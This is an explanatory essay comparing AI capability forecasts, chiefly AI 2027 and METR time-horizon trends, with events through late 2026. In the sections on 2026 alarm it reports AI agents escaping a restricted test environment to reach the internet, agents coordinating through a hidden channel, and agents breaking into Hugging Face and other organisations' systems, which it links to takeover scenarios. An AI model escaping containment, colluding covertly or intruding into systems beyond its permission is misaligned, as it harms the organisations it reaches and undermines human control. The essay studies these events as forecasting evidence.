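The project considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its median forecasts were later. The most likely year can come before the median when much of the probability is spread over many later years. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total chance of arrival reaches 50%.

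These numbers are invented, but there was a real gap between the scenario's timeline and some of the project's forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, while the project's model gave December 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Scott Alexander, another co-author, subtitled his announcement of the scenario, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The absence of a superhuman coder in March 2027 would be only weak evidence against the project's forecasts.

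The project was also more confident about some dates than others. It based the story up to the end of 2026 largely on straight-line extrapolations of computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027 it had to guess how much AI would speed up AI research, and it thought progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. At those extremes, the five-month gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher would last one month or just over two years. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that its role-playing exercises begin in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story close to "a robust prediction". The near-expert hacker and the superhuman coder arrive before then, while the July biology test and the superhuman researcher come later.

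### Why hacking might alarm people first

Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text in a livelier style, predicted in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. This is a more explicit claim about order than the scenario makes. He presented it as his own opinion, which the rest of the team did not necessarily share.

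He gave three reasons: AI was improving especially quickly at coding, a hacker needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Only the first is mainly about what models can do. The other two are about how easily and how often people would turn an ability into an attack. In the expected-harm formula from Anterola and colleagues, the second raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the third raises the number of attempts.

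Alexander's reasons don't account for the formula's third factor, the harm from a successful attack, which gives developers reason to be more cautious about biology. Hacking could therefore alarm the public first even if developers declared biology thresholds crossed first. Alexander did not predict what developers would declare.

He also expected that if AI mastered cyberwarfare, governments would come under intense pressure to intervene. They would restrict openly downloadable models unless developers could guarantee that nobody could train them to hack, and they would treat AI companies somewhat like uranium miners. He thought this would be good for biosafety, because some regulatory framework might already exist by the time AI mastered the production of biological weapons. He allowed that an early terrorist might get lucky with a small boost from a weaker model, so his conclusion applies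 to something closer to the upper biology level than the lower one.

### Alarm in 2025 and 2026

Developers acted on biology first, in 2025, but this was caution inside two companies, and no biological incident had prompted it.

Hacking caused much wider alarm in 2026. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) recounts that when researchers told the model to try to escape a restricted environment, it combined four flaws to reach the internet and emailed a researcher. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, so that they could use it for defence.

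The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, many of which were meant to work separately, left files and messages for one another in a system for managing software packages. They then used exposed credentials and software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. After the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and initially found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems.

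Nothing comparable happened in biology, so Alexander's prediction about alarm looks right. But one of his reasons, the number of human hackers, was irrelevant to the July incidents, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused during tests without any criminal directing them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in October, in *AI #192*, that professional testers and well-meaning hackers were behind most of the important hacks up to then, and that there had been no major damage. That month a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser and collected a $250,000 bounty, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190*. Alexander's reasons about coding and laboratories fit these events much better, because an AI agent can carry out every step of a cyberattack on a computer, while a biological attack still requires someone to grow a pathogen.

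Some of the alarm was about losing control of AI rather than the cyberwar that Alexander had in mind. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued that the Hugging Face hack followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He made the comparison in lectures that 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

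It is also unclear how far the alarm spread beyond specialists, companies and journalists. The survey that the AI Futures Project had chosen to track public attention to AI had shown no increase by August 2026. The project called this its biggest predictive error, but noted that AI seemed far more prominent than a year earlier and that it might have chosen a poor measure.

Alexander's conclusion about regulation can't yet be judged. No developer has declared that a model has crossed the upper level in biology, so governments still have time to write rules in response to hacking first. But events so far haven't followed the path he described. Anthropic put protections against biological misuse in place 11 months before it announced Mythos Preview. In September 2025, without waiting for a hacking scare, California passed a law that covers both AI help with weapons of mass destruction and AI-run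 cyberattacks.

The federal government intervened forcefully in early 2026, but over the terms for military use of AI models. According to FutureSearch, the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused certain terms, and a judge blocked the designation. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the AI Futures Project was still publishing "tentative proposals" for American regulation.

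Rules written for hacking would only partly protect against biological weapons. Limits on who can use a model help against both threats, but other measures, such as faster repair of software flaws or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, help against only one.

### Scenarios with a different order, or none

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, put automated research before the most dangerous weapons in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. Hundreds of millions of copies could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and produce superintelligence. Superintelligence would provide decisive military power, perhaps through hacking that could disable an opponent's forces, and later through drone swarms and new weapons of mass destruction.

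*AI 2027* has the same feedback loop, with AI accelerating AI research, but its officials already see a military advantage in Agent-2, before anyone has automated coding. The events of 2026 fit this order better. In September, OpenAI declared a Critical level of capability in cybersecurity while people still directed its research. This is still consistent with Aschenbrenner's claim, which is about weapons that could decide a war, because breaking out of a hardened browser is far short of that. Both scenarios can be right if dangerous hacking comes before automated research and decisive weapons come after it.

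In lectures in late 2026, Christiano gives an order similar to Aschenbrenner's. He expects AI to start automating AI research and to improve much faster within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. He lists hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons among the advantages such agents would have against humanity. But he thinks an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, so he doesn't assume AI must reach that level before it could cause a catastrophe.

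Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the whole sequence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people and institutions had to adapt to them. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and they expect the later stages to limit the speed of the whole process. On this view, a superhuman coder wouldn't quickly lead to further milestones. A model's dangerous abilities would also be a poor guide to harm, because harm depends on defences that are mostly outside the model. Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws before attackers do.

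Events in 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor more on harm than on speed. AI found many flaws, but defenders and bounty hunters found many of them first, and Mowshowitz's October account mentions no major damage. He warned that the world was "playing on borrowed time", and a few quiet months can't show that defenders will stay ahead. METR's assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster progress in a laboratory is compatible with slow effects outside it. But faster progress there is harder to reconcile with the idea that nothing unusual is happening to AI research.

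The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is easier to test. It predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and that nothing particularly scary would have happened, beyond the hype already present in 2025. The Hugging Face attack has put the second prediction in serious doubt. Whether the first holds depends on what "meaningfully" means, and its deadline is still a year away.

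*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, covers two paths without choosing between them. Either automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and gives way to narrower systems. The scenarios also vary in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. This is useful for planning under uncertainty, but a set of scenarios that includes both rapid growth and a plateau can't be scored as a forecast of the order in which capabilities arrive.

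### How the scenario's pace compares with reality

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast real progress was compared with the scenario. They averaged the results by category and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The answer depends on the averaging method. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than measures of ability.

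A pace of progress can be converted into dates by stretching the scenario's calendar. AI 2027 came out 21 months before January 2027, when its final acceleration begins. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, and the acceleration begins in late 2027. The 33 months to superintelligence become about 51, so it arrives in mid-2029. Stretching everything by the same factor lengthens the gaps between capabilities but keeps their order, which can change only if some capabilities advance faster than others relative to the scenario.

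The individual results did vary a lot:

- **Coding test scores were well behind.** SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and the forecast for mid-2025 was 85%. The actual result was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.
- **Time horizons were on schedule or behind, depending on the curve.** The length of coding task that models completed 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's original model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the project had published, which contained an error.
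- **Revenue was slightly ahead.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion.
- **Help with AI research was behind.** The project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. A METR trial published after the scenario found that programmers took longer with the AI tools of that period.

One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the last of these scores was so low mainly because the graders had changed their minds about the level of help, and much less because of how fast it was growing.

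By August 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used "about 75%". At that pace, the automated coder, a slightly less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, would arrive in mid-2027. The rise from 65% to 75% is poor evidence that AI progress had sped up, because the project had removed older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where coding had done badly.

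Neither set of grades has a numerical score for hacking or biology. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was very good at helping human hackers but that it was unclear how well it could hack alone. They considered biology on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to higher levels of protection. That verdict is too generous, because both companies had done so only as a precaution.

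A rough calculation suggests that AI hacking ability moved ahead of the AI 2027 scenario in 2026. In the scenario, Agent-2 comes close to the best human hackers 22 months after the scenario's publication date. OpenAI declared Astra Critical 17 months after that date. If Astra is at least as good a hacker as Agent-2, hacking advanced at about 1.3 times the scenario's pace (22 ÷ 17). Astra's test results make the match plausible, but the scenario describes Agent-2 too loosely to prove it.

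Earlier comparisons are less reliable. FutureSearch, which had contributed more cautious forecasts to the original project, found parallels between Mythos Preview and both Agent-1 and Agent-2. Hacking arrived about four months late, in April 2026, if Mythos Preview was equivalent to Agent-1, but ten months early if it was equivalent to Agent-2. FutureSearch's writer thought Mythos Preview had not reached Agent-2's ability to survive and replicate by itself, and warned that it is hard to measure how accurate a story is. He listed parallels that he called "unnerving", but moved his forecast for the superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

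Coding was behind schedule in mid-2025 on the measure the project had chosen in advance, but that is harder to say of coding in 2026. The project described its chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as "very on-point". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander also credited the scenario with predicting the quick takeover by coding agents. These are the forecasters' own judgments of a qualitative claim, so they deserve less weight than the test scores. Still, given these judgments, coding is more fairly described as roughly on schedule or somewhat late than as far behind.

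Research may have caught up with the story's schedule since the August grading. In the story, algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress and computing power for the other half, so total progress doubles when AI makes algorithmic progress three times as fast (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). OpenBrain reaches that point in January 2027. On the same assumptions, METR's estimates for Anthropic (progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with AI causing about 80% of the increase) imply that AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by about 2.4. That would be almost exactly on schedule for late 2026, between the multiplier of 2 that OpenBrain gets from its latest version of Agent-1 and the 3 that it gets from Agent-2. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress implies a multiplier between 1.5, the story's level in early 2026, and 4.2, slightly above its level in March 2027.

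If Astra is a fair match for Agent-2, the order in *AI 2027* has held so far, but the gap between capabilities has been longer. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives just one month after near-expert hacking. By late November 2026, almost three months after OpenAI's declaration, no developer had publicly claimed to have a superhuman coder. A longer gap is to be expected if hacking is the easier target. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a superhuman coder has to match the best engineer on every kind of task.

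## Extrapolations from measured trends and models of AI research

The gap between dangerous hacking and automated coding could last months or years. Most attempts to estimate it start from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit METR, describes how this is measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and uses their typical completion time as each task's length. A model then attempts every task several times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to find the task length at which the rate crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, and a model with a two-hour horizon may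 finish a two-hour task in minutes.

### Turning a trend into a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the wait until they reach some target is

wait = log2(target horizon ÷ current horizon) × doubling time.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. It would have to double about 7.4 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, they would reach a working year in November 2027. At four months per doubling, a common later estimate, they would reach it in July 2028. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which would put the date in 2030.

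The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 3 hours 6 minutes, which would have to double 9.3 times to reach a working year.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success: 12 hours, February 2026 | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | Mid-2030 |
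| 80% success: 3 h 6 min, May 2026 | 9.3 | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

Requiring 80% success delays the date by nine to eleven months at the two faster rates, even though the second row starts from a newer model. For a single model, the delay depends on how steeply its success rate falls. In the formula that METR (2026) set out in March, the chance of success on a task of length t is

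p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Setting p to 80% gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon. A steepness of 1 would put it two doublings below. Opus 4.6 had a shallower curve, with an 80% horizon of just over an hour. That is more than three doublings below its 50% horizon, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

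The choice of a working year as the target is also a guess. For the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, Jurkovic's central estimate of the necessary 80% horizon was 1.5 working months, and Lifland's was 10 working years. Those targets are 6.3 doublings apart, which would take 28 months at the 4.5-month doubling time both forecasters used. Lifland chose such a high figure partly because he expected METR's tasks to be easier than real work of the same length. He thought a six-month horizon would be enough on tasks from a real AI company.

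### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. A 2,000-hour target is about 67 times as long as the longest task.

METR also had to estimate the length of some tasks because it had no successful human attempt to time. It calculated in March that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their labeled lengths, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

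With so few long tasks, a model's mistakes on short ones can distort its estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. When METR instead excluded tasks whose text was public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

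These errors affect the forecast dates less than their size in hours suggests. Overestimating a horizon by a factor of two shifts the forecast by only one doubling time. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the low end gives a date of December 2028 and the high end gives September 2027, about 15 months earlier. A change in the trend would matter more than these errors.

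*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of their total computing power, that use can't keep growing so much faster than the total. This is a good reason to doubt that 89-day doublings will last, but it doesn't establish when they will end.

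Relying on the slower trend has also led to forecasting errors. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, based mostly on the longer-run trend with some allowance for faster growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained in March that the estimate for Opus 4.6 had made her forecast look much too conservative within two months.

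Another objection is that METR's method would produce a steady trend almost regardless of what models did. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes this type of curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. The curve does make progress look smoother, and a few tasks can have a large effect. But models have also kept solving more of the long tasks, and the trend could not have continued without that.

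### Test tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project had called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But the benchmark's tasks come with clear instructions and a program can score the results, while much real work is less clearly specified and harder to score. Time horizons also vary between types of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, a lag of about two years if horizons double every four months.

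Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the problem affects even research at AI companies. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts built on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. He concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

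The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, support him on how long the time horizon is. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to those four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR had already estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

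How fast the time horizon grew depends on the success rate. The same rough fit implies that OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the implied 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. OpenAI's four figures don't cover tasks that short, so the 80% result is a guess, but it matches Naam's complaint. OpenAI's agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

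Some of the difference in level comes from how task length is measured. METR compares models with people who are new to a task, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code and would finish the same job sooner. Even so, at four months per doubling, a 50% horizon of just over two hours in October 2026 would not reach a working year until early 2030, about 18 months later than the estimate from METR's figures.

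### Hacking has a trend and biology does not

The UK AI Security Institute has applied METR's method to hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that in early 2023 models could complete hacking tasks that take people less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 tasks that take more than an hour, at a 50% success rate. The report estimates that this task length doubled roughly every eight months, and describes that doubling time as an upper bound. In May 2026 the institute reported that it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months and that the newest models had exceeded the faster trend.

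Neither doubling time would have given a forecaster a good date for the Critical threshold without a good guess at the time horizon it required. If a forecaster in mid-2025, when the horizon was about an hour, had guessed that Critical required a working month, the threshold would have been 7.4 doublings away. The forecast date would have been mid-2030 at eight months per doubling, or spring 2028 at 4.7 months. OpenAI declared Astra Critical in September 2026, before either date.

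The newest models' faster progress partly explains that miss. But a working month was probably also the wrong target, because a dangerous attack doesn't have to involve a very long task. METR doesn't count a search through ten million words as a long task, since many people or AI agents could divide it up. A search for flaws in a large program can often be divided up too, with each agent examining a small part of the code. A large software project is harder to divide up, because a decision in one part constrains the others. Hacking could therefore become dangerous at a shorter time horizon than full automation of coding requires.

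For biology, the institute instead compares models with experts. People with relevant PhDs score about 40% to 50% on its questions, and models first beat its biology experts in 2024. It also grades written laboratory protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol is missing something essential. In one experiment, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

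These results show improvement, but a forecaster can't extrapolate them to a date in the same way. A score out of 10 has a ceiling, and being 60% better than experts at answering questions doesn't correspond to any known amount of danger. Working time is also a poor measure of difficulty in a laboratory, where a culture may take three days to grow regardless of the researcher's skill. Forecasters therefore lack the current horizon and the target that the doubling formula requires.

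### How *AI 2027* dated the superhuman coder

The timelines supplement to *AI 2027* uses two methods, the first of which is a more elaborate version of the doubling calculation. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It then adds about four months for the work of making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they release. A simulation repeats the calculation many times with different values.

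With steady doublings and none of these adjustments, Jurkovic's target of 1.5 months would arrive in December 2028 and Lifland's target of 10 years in 2031. Both forecasters' medians from this method were earlier, in 2027, because the simulation also allows for AI speeding up AI research and often makes each doubling shorter than the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

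That assumption has a strange consequence. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 × 10 = 45 months.

Under this assumption, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, however short it was at the start. The blogger titotal made this a central objection in a June 2025 critique of the supplement. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, Jurkovic's target would arrive only about seven months later. If the doubling time stayed constant, the delay would be more than two years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on what models can do now.

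Lifland had replied to a version of this objection in May. He argued that anyone who makes the starting horizon far shorter should also lower the probability of shrinking doublings, because someone who can manage a one-month project probably has most of the skills for a two-month one, while going from one day to two requires more new skills. He therefore changed the model so that shrinking doublings start out less likely and become more likely as horizons grow. Lifland and Jurkovic report that this moved the first method's median about five months later. The change removes the most absurd results, but the idea of shrinking doublings still rests mainly on intuition about long tasks.

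*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* concludes that METR's measure does not yet provide good evidence that doubling times are shrinking, though it finds more support on an alternative measure that compares models with human reliability. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* noted that the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of that year. In May 2026, the longest 80% horizon was still about three hours.

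Lifland gives more weight to the second method. It starts from RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering, and forecasts when models will reach a score of 1.5, which is roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. A curve fitted to past scores put this in 2026. The method then adds up the further progress needed to get from that score to a superhuman coder. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

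| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

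The totals are only a rough guide, because each estimate has a long upper tail. Lifland's 80% range for working without feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months. The forecasts in that row also differ the most. FutureSearch's forecasters thought that AI agents relied heavily on checking their score as they worked, and on RE-Bench the agents did so about ten times as often as human experts. OpenAI's modest success rates on real research tasks make this concern look justified.

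The simulation then moves the forecast earlier to account for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 8.5, and Jurkovic by 5.5, with smaller speedups along the way. In December 2025 they disclosed an error in this step that had made the median about nine months too early. If the multiplier was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, it should have been 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06.

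A correction in May 2025 had an even larger effect. Lifland improved the model's treatment of diminishing returns so that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress, which moved the first method's median 13 months later. With all the May changes, his medians were February 2029 by the first method and March 2030 by the second.

### From coding to research

The takeoff supplement to *AI 2027* covers the next step, from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It estimates how long human researchers would need to make the remaining progress by themselves, then uses the AI R&D progress multiplier to shorten that time. In the scenario, the multiplier is 4 from March to June 2027 and at least 10 from June to September, so those six months contain at least 3 × 4 + 3 × 10 = 42 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

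The gap is therefore very sensitive to the multiplier. If the step requires 42 months of ordinary progress, it would take about five months at a constant multiplier of 8.5 and just under eight at 5.5. Across Lifland's 80% range for a superhuman coder, from 2.5 to 40, it would take between 17 months and one month. It would take less time if the multiplier rose during the step.

The amount of remaining progress is just as uncertain, because it depends largely on research taste. A program usually works or fails within minutes, but it may take months to find out that a research direction is poor, so companies can't easily train models to avoid poor directions. A superhuman coder that starts with average taste would still have to surpass the best researchers' taste.

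METR has begun to test skills close to research taste. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's updated measurements, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task measures research taste directly, but the results suggest that models' judgement lags behind their coding. This favours a longer gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher than the five or six months in *AI 2027*.

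### The AI Futures Project's changing medians

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both supplements with a single model. Its coding milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model estimates how much progress remains before that point and how much AI will speed up that progress.

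Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 when the project published the model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 in April, and moved Lifland's by a similar amount. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of new METR data. He had also reduced the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Under steady doublings, the second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, so part of the update came from his revised judgement about the target rather than from a measurement.

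By August the project's forecasters had said openly that they were dissatisfied with time horizons. They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also began to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extend that trend to the level they expect from an automated coder. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, if engineers worked twice as fast with AI and the target were 33 times as fast, (uplift − 1) would have to rise from 1 to 32, which is five doublings.

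Uplift is closer than a test score to what forecasters want to know, but it is hard to measure, and forecasters must still use judgement to set the target. The August update moved the project's medians slightly earlier.

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts much more. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A simpler conversion puts it roughly on the scenario's schedule, so the lead depends on the method.

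In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also asked why forecasters had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. That criticism is fair, but forecasters had reason to distrust the companies' estimates, and METR had access to data that nobody outside Anthropic had examined.

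### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without causing a runaway acceleration. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case progress accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose the next generation of models requires three times as much research as the present one. If the present models double the speed of research, the next generation takes 1.5 times as long to develop, and progress slows. If they quadruple the speed, it takes three quarters as long, and progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in a September 2026 paper that this feedback was not yet strong enough.

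Limited computing power is one reason it might stay that way. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a superhuman coder doesn't create more chips. If a project spends a quarter of its time waiting for experiments and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project still runs only four times as fast.

Computing power for training may also grow more slowly. The timelines supplement assumed that its growth rate would halve from 2029, because companies would struggle to keep increasing their spending. In its February grading of the scenario, AI Futures Project expected slower growth in both computing power and research staff. A slowdown would delay an automated coder that had not arrived before it began, but it matters less to anyone who expects one in 2027.

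AI could work around a shortage by designing smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, or making each chip do more work. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments. According to the findings Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that assessment, which had changed several times as Anthropic shared more information.

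METR's findings don't refute Cunningham and colleagues. AI could double the pace of progress once without raising it further, if gains became harder to make as fast as AI improved. According to The Indian Express, most of the help at Anthropic comes from people using AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. To show a self-sustaining loop, the pace would have to keep rising from one generation of models to the next, and roughly a year of faster growth is too short to establish that.

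The redactions make the dispute harder to settle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of runaway acceleration who thought METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is much more alarmed, also called for more concrete evidence. The report should still make sceptics less confident. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's best guess for Anthropic.

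### What the models imply for hacking and coding

None of these forecasts directly predicts whether dangerous hacking will come before automated coding. METR combines hacking and software tasks in a single time horizon, and the AI Futures Project's models leave hacking out. But comparing the forecast dates for automated coding with OpenAI's declaration of a Critical cyber capability on 1 September 2026 gives an order for the two capabilities and a range for the time between them.

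On METR's trend, the 50% software horizon would have been about 40 to 60 hours on the day of that declaration and would reach a working year 15 to 23 months later. Starting instead from OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks lengthens the gap to more than three years. Kokotajlo's April median for the automated coder implies a gap of a little under two years. The project's November forecast implies at most 16 months, because a superhuman researcher in 2027 could also do an automated coder's work.

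In the original *AI 2027* forecasts, the median dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2027 to 2033, all later than Critical hacking ability. But the forecasters' 80% ranges began in 2025, 2026 or 2027, so some allowed for a superhuman coder to come first. No developer has publicly claimed a superhuman coder, so the main thing left to forecast is the length of the gap between the two.

OpenAI's models may also have reached the lower threshold for AI research (High) after the upper threshold for hacking (Critical). According to *2027*, on the personal blog therandomarchivist, OpenAI classified a model called Astra 6.2 as High in AI self-improvement in November 2026. If that is right, the classification came more than two months after OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

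## Developers' predictions about their own models

AI companies can test models months before anyone else sees them, which gives them an advantage over outside forecasters. They also have a stake in the result, and they decide when to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and their executives have made more than a dozen predictions about their own models that are specific enough to compare with what happened.

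### Two to three years

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive sorted AI risks into three periods for a US Senate subcommittee. He said problems such as bias and misinformation were already present or imminent. In two to three years, he said, AI might be good enough at science and engineering that people could use it to cause large-scale destruction, especially in biology. He placed the danger from highly autonomous systems last, without giving a date.

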